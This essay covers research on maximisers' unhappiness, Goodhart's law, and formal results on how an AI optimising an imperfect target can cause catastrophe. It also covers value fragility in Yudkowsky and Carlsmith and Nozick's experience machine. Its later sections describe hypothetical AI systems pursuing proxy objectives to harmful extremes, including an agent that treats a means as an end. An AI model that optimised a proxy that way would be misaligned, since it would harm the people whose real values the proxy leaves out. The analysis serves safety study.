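Even someone who thinks people should always choose the best option has reason to ask whether trying to do so makes people unhappy. If it does, those who always seek the best might do better by their own standard if they gave up the habit. Psychologists have studied this question since 2002, when a group of them wrote a questionnaire to identify people with this habit.

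### A questionnaire for maximisers

Simon thought that everyone satisfices, because nobody can examine every option. In *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002) proposed that people differ in how far they seek the best. They wrote 13 statements, such as "I never settle for second best", and asked people to rate their agreement from 1 to 7. Five more statements measured how prone people are to regret. The 1,747 respondents came from seven groups, which included students in the United States and Canada, nurses at a seminar, people at a train station and people waiting for jury service.

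Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that two scores have no linear relation. Maximising had a correlation of −0.25 with happiness, 0.34 with depression and 0.52 with regret. The link with happiness is real but modest. If both scores follow the usual bell curve, a person in the top half for maximising has about a 58 per cent chance of being in the bottom half for happiness, compared with 50 per cent if the scores were unrelated. The correlation with happiness also varied between groups, from −0.34 among 72 students at one American college to −0.10 among 401 students in Vancouver.

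The researchers asked the Vancouver students to recall a recent purchase of about $5 or $500. Those with higher maximising scores had considered more products and taken longer to decide, but they hadn't spent more. They were also slightly less pleased with what they bought. This remained true after the researchers adjusted for how happy the students were in general, although the correlation was only −0.13.

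### Higher salaries and lower satisfaction

A maximiser might accept some unhappiness in exchange for better results. Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006) studied both happiness and results in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*. In November 2001 they gave 11 of the statements to 548 graduating students at 11 American colleges and universities, and they surveyed them again in February and May as the job search went on. They called the higher-scoring half maximisers and the lower-scoring half satisficers.

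The maximisers accepted jobs that paid an average of $44,515 a year, compared with $37,085 for the satisficers. But when the students rated their satisfaction with the job from 1 to 9, the maximisers averaged 7.02 and the satisficers 7.58. The maximisers had also felt more stressed, tired and worried at every stage. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for sex, age, subject, grades and whether the university was among the top 15. Maximisers didn't receive significantly more interviews or offers. Their greater reliance on careers advisers, company rankings, family and comparisons with their peers seems to explain part of the difference in pay.

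A 20 per cent difference in salary is large. Both groups were fairly satisfied, though, and their satisfaction scores differed by only about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. Many students dropped out of the study or had no job by May. The main analyses of salary and satisfaction had 115 degrees of freedom, which implies they used fewer than 130 of the original 548 students.

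Participants gave these ratings before they started work, and half of the satisfaction score came from a question about how confident they were of having made the right choice. A maximiser may doubt that her job is the best she could have found and still enjoy it once she starts. The maximisers may also have been less satisfied because their better-paid jobs were worse in other ways, such as having longer hours or less pleasant colleagues.

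### Comparison, expectations and regret

Psychologists have several explanations for why seeking the best might make people less satisfied. One is that it encourages them to compare themselves with others. A diner can tell whether her meal is good enough by tasting it, but to judge whether it is the best she could have ordered, she has to look at the other plates. Schwartz and colleagues tested this with 54 students, who each solved anagrams beside another student secretly working for the experimenters. This second student worked either about twice as fast as the participant or about half as fast.

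After working beside the faster partner, maximisers lowered their ratings of their own ability by 1.71 points on a seven-point scale, and satisficers by 0.79. Maximisers' bad moods also increased more. Both differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but neither reached the usual standard of statistical significance, so the experiment supports the theory only weakly.

Another explanation is that more options raise people's expectations. When one company provides everyone's telephone service, a customer with a bad line has no better option and no reason to blame herself. Once she can choose among many companies, she expects a good line, and a bad one seems to be her own fault. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that this combination of disappointment and self-blame could explain the link between maximising and depression, but this is speculation that they didn't test.

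The third explanation is regret. Someone who wants the best must wonder about every option she turned down or never looked at. In the job-search study, students who fantasised about other jobs, or wished they had pursued more options, were less satisfied with the job they took, and these two tendencies statistically explained about half of the link between maximising and lower satisfaction. When Schwartz and colleagues controlled for regret, the link between maximising and happiness shrank from −0.25 to −0.08. But an unhappy person may dwell on missed opportunities whatever caused her unhappiness, so these results don't show that regret came first.

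The researchers used a bargaining game as a better test of whether regret explains why maximisers are dissatisfied. In each round, a student offered the computer a share of some money, and if the computer refused, neither side got anything. In one version, students also learned the lowest offer the computer would have accepted, so they could see when they had offered too much. If regret were the explanation, this version should have bothered maximisers most. They were less satisfied than satisficers overall, but the gap was no larger in this version. The researchers point out that maximisers made lower offers when they knew they would learn the minimum, which may have spared them some regret. This could be right, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results.

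### What the questionnaire measures

The questionnaire has drawn the most criticism. Some of its statements are about wanting the best, but others are about difficulty choosing, such as "I often find it difficult to shop for a gift for a friend", and one is about fantasising about a different life. A person may agree with these because she is anxious or indecisive, and anxious people are less happy on average. If so, the questionnaire would show some link with unhappiness even if wanting the best did no harm.

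Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008), in *Are maximizers really unhappy?*, wrote a new scale that focuses on wanting the best option. It keeps three of the original statements and adds six, including "I don't like having to settle for 'good enough'". They gave both scales to 191 American students and found these correlations.

| | Original scale | New scale |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | −0.24 | 0.04 |
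| Neuroticism | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Indecisiveness | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Regret | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Effort spent on past decisions, such as choosing a flat | 0.08 | 0.21 |

The new scale was better at identifying people who had put effort into finding the best option. These people were no less satisfied with their lives, though they were still more prone to regret. With a sample of 191, a weak link with life satisfaction remains possible, but one as strong as −0.24 is unlikely.

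*On the meaning and measurement of maximization* (Cheek and Schwartz, 2016) reviews the 11 maximization scales published by then. It describes an analysis by Nenkov and colleagues of more than 5,000 people's answers to the original questionnaire. Of the three parts the analysis separated, high standards had no relation to happiness, depression or life satisfaction. People who found decisions difficult were more depressed and less satisfied with life, and people who searched through many alternatives were also less satisfied. On a later scale, searching had no relation to happiness, so the evidence about difficulty is more consistent than the evidence about searching.

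Cheek and Schwartz conclude that maximising has two components, the goal of choosing the best and the strategy of searching for and comparing alternatives. They treat difficulty and regret as possible causes or effects of maximising. They also distinguish wanting the best from having high standards, because a satisficer can have very high standards and stop as soon as something meets them. Diab and colleagues' scale sometimes blurs this distinction, since a satisficer like this could agree that she has "the highest standards", but Cheek and Schwartz still recommend a shortened version of it as the best measure of the goal. People with high self-esteem may also be more inclined to think they deserve the best, which could hide some of the harm of wanting it.

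On this definition, someone who wants the best washing machine and buys the one a consumer magazine ranks first is not a maximiser, because she hasn't searched. Philosophers would say she maximises if no available machine is better. The fairy-tale hero who can wish for any sum doesn't need to search either. The psychological evidence is mostly about people who have to look for options and can't be sure they have seen them all. Cheek and Schwartz expect the unhappiest people to be those who want the best, search for it and lack the means to find it.

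Later researchers have mostly kept the two components separate. Vargová, Zibrínová and Baník (2020), in *The way of making choices*, found the distinction useful among 514 people in Slovakia, and Jia and Ma (2024), in *The Adaptive Function of Maximizing Decision-Making Style*, argue that a total score hides how the goal and the strategy work together. Culture may also matter. Cheek and Schwartz cite early studies in which the link between maximizing and well-being varied by country, but they consider the question unresolved.

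### Whether seeking the best causes unhappiness

Even with a perfect questionnaire, a correlation between maximising and unhappiness would not show which came first. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that unhappy people may be disappointed by most of what they choose, blame their choices, and try harder to choose well next time. Maximising would then be a result of unhappiness, and might also add to it.

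Surveys that follow people over time provide limited evidence on this question. *Choosing to be happy?* used a large national sample and found that older adults reported less maximising than younger ones, and that less maximising was associated with better well-being two years later. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences and misfortunes. But a calm temperament could make someone both less inclined to maximise and happier.

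Experiments are stronger evidence. Cheek and Schwartz report that Ma and Roese put people into a maximising frame of mind by prompting them to compare things and aim for the best. These people felt more regret and dissatisfaction, and were more likely to return or exchange what they had chosen. So aiming for the best while comparing options can probably reduce satisfaction with a purchase. But these results don't establish that a lifelong habit of doing so makes people depressed.

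Records of real purchases give similar results. *Maximizers Abandon More Before Decisions, Regret More After Decisions* (2025) measured maximising from the 2022 records of shoppers on Taobao, China's largest online marketplace, rather than from people's descriptions of themselves, and linked maximising to more regret. But maximising may also have benefits that offset the regret. *A New Look at the Impact of Maximizing on Unhappiness* found that maximisers had more regret, which went with lower well-being, and also more hope of success, which went with higher well-being.

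### Mill's question

The idea that people can miss happiness by aiming at it is much older than these studies. The best-known account is in John Stuart Mill's *Autobiography* (1873). Mill's father had brought him up as a follower of Bentham, and from the age of fifteen Mill wanted to reform the world and thought doing so would make him happy. In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if every change he hoped for in institutions and opinions came about at once. He realised he would not, and fell into a depression that lasted for months.

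Mill came to believe that people are happy only if they care about something other than their own happiness, such as other people's happiness, the improvement of mankind or an art they pursue for its own sake. "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so," he wrote. Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, called this the fundamental paradox of hedonism. Mill's crisis is an odd illustration of it, because he had been working for the improvement of mankind all along. He blamed his education, which he thought had worn away his feelings by training him to analyse everything. The crisis shows more clearly that someone can devote himself to a goal and then find that reaching it would give him no pleasure.

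The paradox is no objection to hedonism as an account of what is good. Mill still believed that happiness was the end of life, and changed his mind only about how to reach it. The psychological studies also bear only on how to pursue what is good. Suppose that a long search finds a woman a job that adds 6 units to her well-being, but the worry and regret take away 8. She would have been better off with a shorter search, and a maximiser who counts worry and regret as consequences will agree. If they took away only 4 units, the long search would have been worth it, even if she complained about it. In both cases, the job she found is better than the one she would have settled for.

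The people who choose an outcome also may not be the people who live with it. If planners compared thousands of possible futures and always regretted the ones they rejected, their regret would make them worse off. But it would not affect whether the future they chose was better for the billions of people in it, who might never think about the alternatives.

Mill also worried that in the reformed society, where everyone would be free and physically comfortable, life's pleasures might stop being pleasures because people no longer had to struggle for them. That would be a serious problem for common-sense utopia. Reading Wordsworth's poems in 1828 reassured him. They gave him a quiet enjoyment of natural beauty and of feelings he shared with other people. He thought everyone could have such pleasures, and that they would grow richer as people's lives improved.

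## How pursuing one target to the extreme can destroy other goods

Searching for the best option can cause the searcher worry and regret. It can also do harm when it succeeds, if the searcher has maximized only a stand-in for what they cared about. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after a remark Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975, and it is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, if inspectors judge a hospital by how long patients wait after they enter, short waits are a fair sign of good care until managers learn to shorten the recorded waits by keeping patients outside in ambulances.

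A target can fail even when nobody cheats, because a measure that correlates with what people want at ordinary values may stop doing so at extreme ones. This is called extremal Goodhart. It matters most if someone optimises the future for a single target, because nobody has experience of such extreme values of the measure.

### From familiar cases to unfamiliar ones

Pleasure is one possible target, and in ordinary life it is a fair guide to much else that people value. Those who enjoy their lives most tend to have friends, good health and interesting things to do, partly because these things cause pleasure and partly because nobody knows how to produce much lasting pleasure without them. A government that tried to increase pleasure by familiar means would pay for things a pluralist would also support, such as medicine and parks.

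A stronger search considers more options, including drugs, electrodes in the brain and eventually hedonium. Pleasure and friendship went together because of how human brains and lives work, but hedonium doesn't involve human brains or lives. Any energy used for friendship could be used for pleasure instead. A search that ranks options by pleasure alone will therefore choose a future without friends, even if pleasure and friendship have gone together in every case anyone has seen.

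The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar point about moral theories, in an essay quoted in Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism*. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all agree that we should give to charity and shouldn't steal from the poor. Alexander thinks they agree because they fitted their theories to the same everyday cases. But utilitarianism, taken far enough, would have us fill the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality would have us spend all our time singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares the theories to train lines around San Francisco that share a stretch of track. It doesn't matter which train you take between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but if you stay on, the Red Line takes you to Richmond and the Green Line takes you to Warm Springs, which is far from Richmond.

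In Alexander's first examples, the divergence is mild. The person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip, though she usually has a strong one. Scandinavian countries come out happiest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, and Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel. Someone who used either question to look for a happy country would still find one. Alexander acknowledges that the moral theories diverge much further, because a believer would regard a universe of drugged rats as an abomination rather than a close second. Knowing that two things diverge at the extremes therefore doesn't tell us how much we would lose by pursuing one of them.

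### Ten units of effort and two goods

A small example shows what the loss depends on. Suppose the earlier society, with ten units of effort to divide between knowledge and friendship, has planners who target knowledge alone. Both goods have diminishing returns. The benefit of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, so four times the effort produces twice the benefit. If value is additive, total value is the sum of the two square roots. If it is multiplicative, we can use the square root of the product.

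| Effort on knowledge | Effort on friendship | Sum of the square roots | Square root of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 0 |

If the society starts with one unit of effort on knowledge, value rises with knowledge until effort is divided equally between knowledge and friendship. Planners who had seen only those years might think they had found an excellent target. After that, each further gain in knowledge adds less value than the loss of friendship takes away.

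Putting all ten units into knowledge keeps 3.16 / 4.47, or 71 per cent, of the best possible value under the additive rule, and nothing under the multiplicative one. With n goods, putting everything into one keeps 1 divided by the square root of n under the additive rule, which is 50 per cent with four goods and 10 per cent with a hundred. Under the multiplicative rule it keeps nothing, however many goods there are. In the two-good case, spending just 1 per cent of the effort on friendship raises the share kept from 71 to 77 per cent under the additive rule and from zero to 20 per cent under the multiplicative one.

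The rule also determines whether greater wealth can make up for the loss. If the planners had a thousand units and spent them all on knowledge, the additive value would be 31.6. This is 71 per cent of the best they could do with that many units, and seven times the value of the balanced society with ten. An additive pluralist could therefore think that a future devoted to one target was better than anything on Earth today. Under the multiplicative rule, the extra units would add no value.

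### Why noise is not enough

An imperfect target can keep working however hard we push it, although Goodhart's law is easily read as saying that every such target eventually fails. Suppose an option's score on the target is its true value plus an independent error. Both are normally distributed with mean zero, and the variance is 4 for the value and 1 for the error. An option's expected value is then 4/5 of its score, so an option that scores 5 has an expected value of 4, and one that scores 10 has an expected value of 8. The option with the highest score will usually be worth a little less than its score, but its expected value still rises as we select harder.

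*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this result to values and errors that are correlated with each other. If the two are jointly normal and value varies more than error, expected value rises without limit as we raise the minimum score we accept. Among the options that meet this minimum, the correlation between score and value shrinks towards zero. The score is therefore a poor guide to which of these options is best, but all of them are likely to be very good. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

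Collapse requires a further premise, such as a heavy-tailed error, meaning that enormous errors, though rare, are much more common than a bell curve would imply. If enormous values are not similarly common, an enormous score nearly always results from an enormous error. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which large errors also tend to occur where value is low. In one version, the average value is 1 before selection but only about 0.0025 among options that score above 20.

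If pleasure is the score, a pluralist would say the error is the difference between how much pleasure an option contains and how good it is. On this view, the difference is very large for hedonium, and the design choices that make it so large also remove the other goods. But a hedonist thinks there is no error, and we can't tell from the mathematics which of them is right.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that people who train AI systems can't tell in advance where a target will stop working, and that collapse is plausibly the default outcome of strong optimisation. The first claim is easier to accept than the second. If we don't know how the errors are distributed, we can't rule out collapse, but that isn't evidence that the errors have heavy tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common such tails are in practice.

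### Targets that leave something out

In the ten-unit example, the worst that can happen to friendship is that there is none. Many real goods can turn into their opposites, as when friendship turns into hatred or health into pain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that an incomplete target can then do unlimited damage. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a machine acting for her has a target that includes only some of them. They make these assumptions:

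- Value increases continuously with every attribute.
- A constraint, such as limited resources, forces trade-offs between the attributes.
- The target increases with each attribute it includes and ignores at least one.
- The machine eventually brings the target as close as it can to its highest possible level.
- Anyone who pushed the world far enough in any direction would make it either impossible or undesirable. More exactly, for any level of value, the possible states at or above that level form a compact set, one that is closed and doesn't extend for ever in any direction.

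For any level of value, however terrible, the machine will end up at or below it if one of the ignored attributes can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that the last assumption is necessary. Without it, a machine could push some incomplete target to the limit and not always end up that low.

The proof starts with the state that scores highest on the target among those still acceptable to the person. The machine can always beat that score by taking a little more from an ignored attribute and giving it to a targeted one. Since no acceptable state scores higher, the new state must be unacceptable. The machine stops making such trades only when the ignored attributes can't fall any further.

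Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the last assumption, given some conditions on how the attributes' values and resource requirements add up. Suppose that an amount a of either knowledge or friendship is worth 1 − e^(−a), where e is about 2.718, and that the two amounts can't total more than 10. Each good is worth at most 1, but a negative amount does harm that grows very quickly. An equal division is worth about 1.99. If friendship can't fall below zero, targeting knowledge alone leaves a value of about 1, roughly half the best. If friendship can fall to −5, the machine will push it there to raise knowledge to 15, and the total value will be about −146. The machine does this because its target still rises with knowledge, even when more knowledge adds almost no value.

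If value were just the sum of the two goods, with no diminishing returns on either, the machine could keep trading friendship for knowledge without reducing total value. The set of acceptable states would then be unbounded, and the theorem would not apply. The theorem therefore assumes that no amount of one good can make up for unlimited losses in another. Many pluralists accept this, but an additive pluralist who puts no limit on the value of pleasure may reject it.

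Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example involves a much smaller loss. A website's value is the sum of four attributes, which are its advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of its content and the well-being of its community. The sum of the attributes' squares can't exceed 100. Whichever two attributes the website targets, value rises for a while, levels off, and then falls below where it began. This is another form of the square-root rule. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each attribute. Maximising the sum of two attributes gives about 7.1 of each and nothing of the others, for a total of about 14.1, which is again 71 per cent of the best.

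### Targets that leave nothing out

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) asks when maximising a simplified stand-in for one's values is harmful, and suggests that the answer causes problems for applying decision theory. He objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only targets that omit some good, since a target might include every good but simplify how they combine. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) took up this suggestion in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* and found that including every good doesn't guarantee safety.

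Cross and colleagues consider targets that increase with everything people care about but weigh those things differently than people do. Maximising such a target produces an efficient result, meaning that no good could be increased without reducing another. But efficient results can be terrible. Cross and colleagues give the example of an automated restaurant whose target includes both the number of meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. Serving a huge number of dreadful meals is efficient, because making the meals better would mean serving fewer. Serving them therefore maximises some target that counts both goods. In their model, maximising a target of this kind can hold people's value down to a given level exactly when some efficient state is that bad.

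In the ten-unit example, a target of ten times the effort on knowledge plus the effort on friendship includes both goods. But it is highest when all ten units go to knowledge, which is worth nothing under the multiplicative rule. Suppose instead that the planners recognise that both goods have diminishing returns, and their only mistake is to count knowledge twice as heavily as they should. They maximise 2 × √knowledge + √friendship by putting eight units into knowledge and two into friendship. This keeps 95 per cent of the best additive value and 80 per cent of the best multiplicative value. Planners can therefore get the weights wrong by a factor of two and lose fairly little, provided the target has roughly the right shape.

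Cross and colleagues also ask whether testing a target could rule out catastrophe. Two trains approach a junction where an agent controls two switches. Value is 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and 0 if both turn, because they crash. A target that is right in the first three cases but gives the crash a score of 1 will lead anyone who maximises it to cause the crash. In worlds that vary continuously, a target with this kind of flaw can pass any test that allows some error, however strict. One way to construct it is to take the true values and add a spike at the worst possible state, narrow enough to pass the test. A maximiser would seek out that state, even though random testing would almost never find the spike.

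This shows that disastrous targets exist, not that anyone is likely to adopt one. Cross and colleagues say so, and they expect the most natural targets that pass a strict test to work well. A guarantee that the target never differs from true value by more than some amount d in any state would also rule out the spike. The state with the highest score would then be at most 2d worse than the best state, since the target can overrate the first by d and underrate the second by d. An error that is small everywhere therefore does little harm, however hard someone optimises. The danger comes from targets that are accurate in the cases people have checked and badly wrong elsewhere.

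An agent can go badly wrong by treating a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that must pass through an intermediate state to reach its real goal, then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and the agent can reach it about once every thousand steps, averaging 0.1 points per step. If the target mistakenly gives 5 points for every step in the intermediate state, the agent scores highest by staying there forever and never reaching the goal.

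Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to show that catastrophe is the usual result when a very capable agent pursues a fixed target defined by outcomes. They start by observing that incompetence is fairly safe. An untrained robot will just fall over, whereas a brilliant robot with an arbitrary target would rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They then prove that to avoid this, a target must contain a minimum amount of information about people's values, equal to D divided by p. D is larger the more rarely arbitrary targets turn out well, and p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome.

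The limit can be less forbidding than it sounds. Suppose anything below 0.5 counts as a catastrophe and pursuing an arbitrary target yields about 0.001, including an allowance for variation in the results. D is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the target needs at least four billion bits of information, or half a gigabyte, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. Marklund and colleagues get impossible amounts by supposing that it could take terabytes to identify a single safe outcome. Much of what a sceptic would dispute is this assumption that safe outcomes are unimaginably rare.

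Their main theorem also assumes that knowing how good one outcome is doesn't help us predict how good any other is. People's values don't fit this assumption, since someone who knows that friendship is good in Cardiff can reasonably guess that it is good in Bangkok. Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption by grouping equally good outcomes, but learning about one group still doesn't help us predict the value of another. More encouragingly, they also prove that, under a mild condition, even a target that contains very little information can improve on acting blindly if the agent pursues it weakly enough. The planners with ten units were in a similar position in the early years, when knowledge and value were still rising together.

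### Carlsmith on value fragility

Yudkowsky uses examples to argue that human values are fragile, such as a future in which people have lost only their capacity for boredom. Carlsmith looks for the general argument behind the examples, and the closest he finds is extremal Goodhart. A slightly wrong target may agree with true value among the options people normally consider, but extreme optimisation searches a vastly larger space. If the correlation breaks down there, the highest possible score is no evidence of true value, and we should expect the option that achieves it to be about as good as one picked at random. That option is probably worthless, since most arrangements of matter are worthless to us.

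Carlsmith doesn't think this proves that a target must be exactly right. Someone still has to explain when and why the correlation breaks down in a harmful way, because in the benign form of Goodhart's law, harder selection keeps producing better results. He also repeats Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special kinds of small differences. Removing boredom from a list of human values is a small edit that may greatly change what the list recommends.

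In a later essay, he defines value fragility as a relation between two agents who would endorse slightly different values after reflection. It holds if a future optimised very intensely for one agent's values would by default be quite low in value according to the other's. He treats whether people's values would converge on reflection as a separate question. Everyone might arrive at the same values, even though slightly different values would have led to disaster. Or people might never quite agree, yet each might be delighted with the others' ideal futures. We should expect people to dislike each other's ideal futures only if their values still differ after reflection and such differences matter enormously under optimisation.

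The argument from extremal Goodhart applies however small the differences in values are, so it should apply between humans too. Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would accept a universe of repeated bliss, or lives spent in machines that simulate experience. On Yudkowsky's view, these friends would destroy nearly everything of value. Classical utilitarians, who are hedonists, have much in common with negative utilitarians, who want only to prevent suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, and negative utilitarians would leave it empty. Even classical utilitarians might disagree slightly about which pleasure is best, with each group wanting its own kind of hedonium and regarding the others' as nearly worthless. Many people also care most about themselves and their families, and would not be satisfied by a future that was ideal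 for someone else and their family.

The same reasoning applies to one person over time. If a book or a love affair changed what I valued even slightly, my later self would create a future that I would now consider worthless. I could trust only my present self. Carlsmith follows the argument to this conclusion but doesn't accept it. He thinks many people, given such power, would make a future far better than one full of paperclips.

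The conclusion is implausible enough to cast doubt on the argument, at least in its unrestricted form. If most of us would be content with many of our neighbours' ideal futures, then small differences in values are not always disastrous, even under extreme optimisation, and we need to know which ones are. But our intuitions about neighbours may be unreliable, because we tend to picture them as powerful people with ordinary human habits rather than as people who work out a consistent theory of value and rearrange every galaxy to satisfy it.

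Carlsmith also gives cases in which value fragility plainly fails. Someone who wants there to be at least one paperclip will be completely satisfied by a universe that someone else has filled with paperclips. A person who cares only about avoiding suffering will not object to a universe of paperclips or rocks, but a paperclip maximiser would object to an empty universe, so fragility can hold in one direction and not the other. Fragility can also fail if agents care to some extent about what others value. In the ten-unit example, planners who cared about knowledge might still give friendship a tenth of a unit for other people's sake. That would preserve most of the additive value, but only a fifth of the multiplicative value.

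### Whether anyone would optimise so hard

Carlsmith is unsure how extreme the optimisation has to be. Even a half-hearted paperclip maker would produce very little that human beings value, which suggests that mild optimisation can be bad enough. But paperclips are very different from what we value, so a better test is a pair of similar views, such as total utilitarianism, which favours the greatest sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism, which favours the highest average. The two views agree about every policy when the population is fixed. They differ when someone can create new people, and differ dramatically when someone can create trillions of people whose lives are barely worth living. He thinks values this close diverge only when the optimisation is somewhat extreme, but nobody has worked out how extreme it must be.

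Carlsmith also questions whether powerful agents would optimise in this way. Discussions of AI often assume that a highly intelligent system will have a single utility function and maximise it. He considers this a substantive hypothesis that the usual coherence arguments don't establish. An agent might follow rules that don't depend on outcomes, care mainly about the near future, or value many different things. Some researchers are looking for ways to build capable agents that optimise less hard.

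Much depends on whether an agent's values are resource-hungry, meaning that more matter and energy always make a significant difference to it. An agent that could get 99 per cent of its possible value from a very small share of the universe would give up little by leaving the rest to others. If an agent has several values, however, the most resource-hungry of them will eventually account for most of the resources it uses. Carlsmith accepts this, but points out that we would have to show that the agent has a resource-hungry value.

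Even then, its other values need not disappear. Suppose an agent assigns hedonium one point per unit of resources, and friendship ten points times the square root of the units devoted to it. The next unit of resources adds more value if it goes to friendship until friendship has 25 units, and after that all further resources should go to hedonium. An agent with a thousand units will devote 25 to friendship and 975 to hedonium, and an agent with a million will devote the same 25 to friendship and 999,975 to hedonium. If 25 units were enough to support everyone on Earth, hedonium could fill nearly all of the universe while friendship on Earth continued much as before.

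## Whether a future of one perfect experience would be worth having

If hedonium filled the distant galaxies while life on Earth went on as before, nearly everything in the universe would be one pleasant experience, repeated countless times. How good this would be depends on what the repeated experience is worth. Yudkowsky thinks a future with nothing but that experience would be worth almost nothing, while a hedonist may think no future could be better.

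### Minds with one value missing

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morality. He would still welcome a future that doesn't look human, such as a galaxy of strange beings who trade unimaginable goods and enjoy pleasures he could never share. To show what he fears, he imagines three minds that each have nearly all our values but lack one.

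Yudkowsky imagines three minds, each lacking something that humans value. The first has no aversion to repetition, so it finds a single highly optimised experience and replays it until the end of time, as far out into space as it can reach. The second wants the feelings that people most enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, though it has done none of these things. The third values everything that we value except experience itself. It makes real discoveries, but it isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky doesn't know whether this third mind is possible.

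He concludes that losing any one of several components of human value would make the future worthless, though he doesn't think this is true of every component. In effect, he applies the multiplicative rule to a few goods.

Yudkowsky also predicts that a mind without human boredom would produce such a future. Many people expect any intelligent mind to get bored eventually, since a mind that never tried anything new would miss better options. He replies that a mind can explore without being bored. Suppose it has 1,000 days left, and its best activity so far is worth 10 a day. A day of searching means giving up 10 for a 1 per cent chance of finding an activity worth 12. The expected gain is 0.01 × 2 × 999, or about 20, so it should search. Once it has tried its most promising ideas and the chance has fallen to 0.1 per cent, the expected gain is only about 2, so it should repeat its best activity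 for the rest of its days. A human would want a change anyway.

One reader objected that minds with rivals must keep learning, because their rivals keep changing the world around them. If so, curiosity might survive wherever competition did. But whether minds will end up repeating one experience is a separate question from whether that future would be worth having. A hedonist could agree that most powerful minds would end up this way and hope that the experience was pleasant, while a pluralist could think such a future worthless and also think it will never happen.

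### Joy without discovery

Yudkowsky defended the value of real discoveries in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). The futurist Greg Stock had argued that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't take them. Stock answered that the pills would be far more fun than doing the science, and Yudkowsky replied that he would then make sure never to take them.

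Stock might say that people want to make discoveries only because discoveries make them happy. Yudkowsky answers that a result of an action need not be the whole reason for it. Someone who takes ibuprofen so that she can finish writing an article also gets rid of her headache. She is glad of that for its own sake, but it may not be her main reason for taking the pill. To reduce all value to happiness, a hedonist has to show that only happiness counts in our decisions, not just that it always counts for something.

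Yudkowsky sees no worth in things that nobody experiences, such as a screensaver that produces beautiful pictures in a closed room. In his view, full value requires both a real discovery and a person who takes joy in it.

This is a weaker claim than the one in *Value is Fragile*. Suppose a discovery that someone enjoys is worth 10. The joy alone might be worth 4, even if full value requires both. The future would be worth almost nothing only if joy without discovery were nearly as worthless as the pictures in the closed room. The story of the pills doesn't show that, because someone can refuse Stock's pills and still think that a person who takes them is having a good time.

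### Feeling bored and being boring

Yudkowsky has also tried to say which kinds of repetition matter. People breathe and think all their lives without tiring of either. Breathing is too simple to vary much and makes other activities possible, while thinking is so general that it can always have new content. He wants novelty in activities between these two extremes, where people can learn something new. Playing one level of a video game for ever would be repetitive even if the pixels changed colour slightly each time.

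Some of Yudkowsky's readers doubted that this was a universal human value. They pointed to people who happily go bowling or play the same racing game thousands of times, or who succeed in the same way year after year. Yudkowsky answered that these people's lives are less repetitive than they look, since they still vary their meals, journeys and films. He is probably right about most of them. It is less clear that they value variety for its own sake, because they might enjoy their meals less if they always ate the same thing.

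Hedonium would never feel bored. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from being objectively boring. Boredom is a state of mind that future technology could presumably remove, but an activity might be objectively boring even if it fascinated everyone who took part. John Rawls's example of a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass illustrates the difference, though Rawls used it for another purpose. The man is never bored, but many people would say that his life is dull, and that a pill that made him enjoy it even more would not make it less dull.

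Yudkowsky's complaint about the repeated experience has to be that it is objectively boring. A hedonist can agree that it is and still ask why that matters when nobody in that future feels bored.

### Nozick's machine

In the best-known argument that feelings are not all that matters, Nozick (1974, *The Experience Machine*) asks us to suppose that scientists could give us any experiences we liked by stimulating our brains while we floated in a tank. We could feel that we were writing a great novel or making a friend. We would choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and while in the tank we would believe it was all really happening. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need us to stay outside.

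Nozick expects us to refuse and suggests three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind nor witty. And the machine would confine us to a world made by humans, with no contact with anything deeper. He then imagines more machines to supply what the first one lacks. One would turn us into whoever we wished to be, and another would bring about any result we would have produced. He thinks we would still object to machines living our lives for us.

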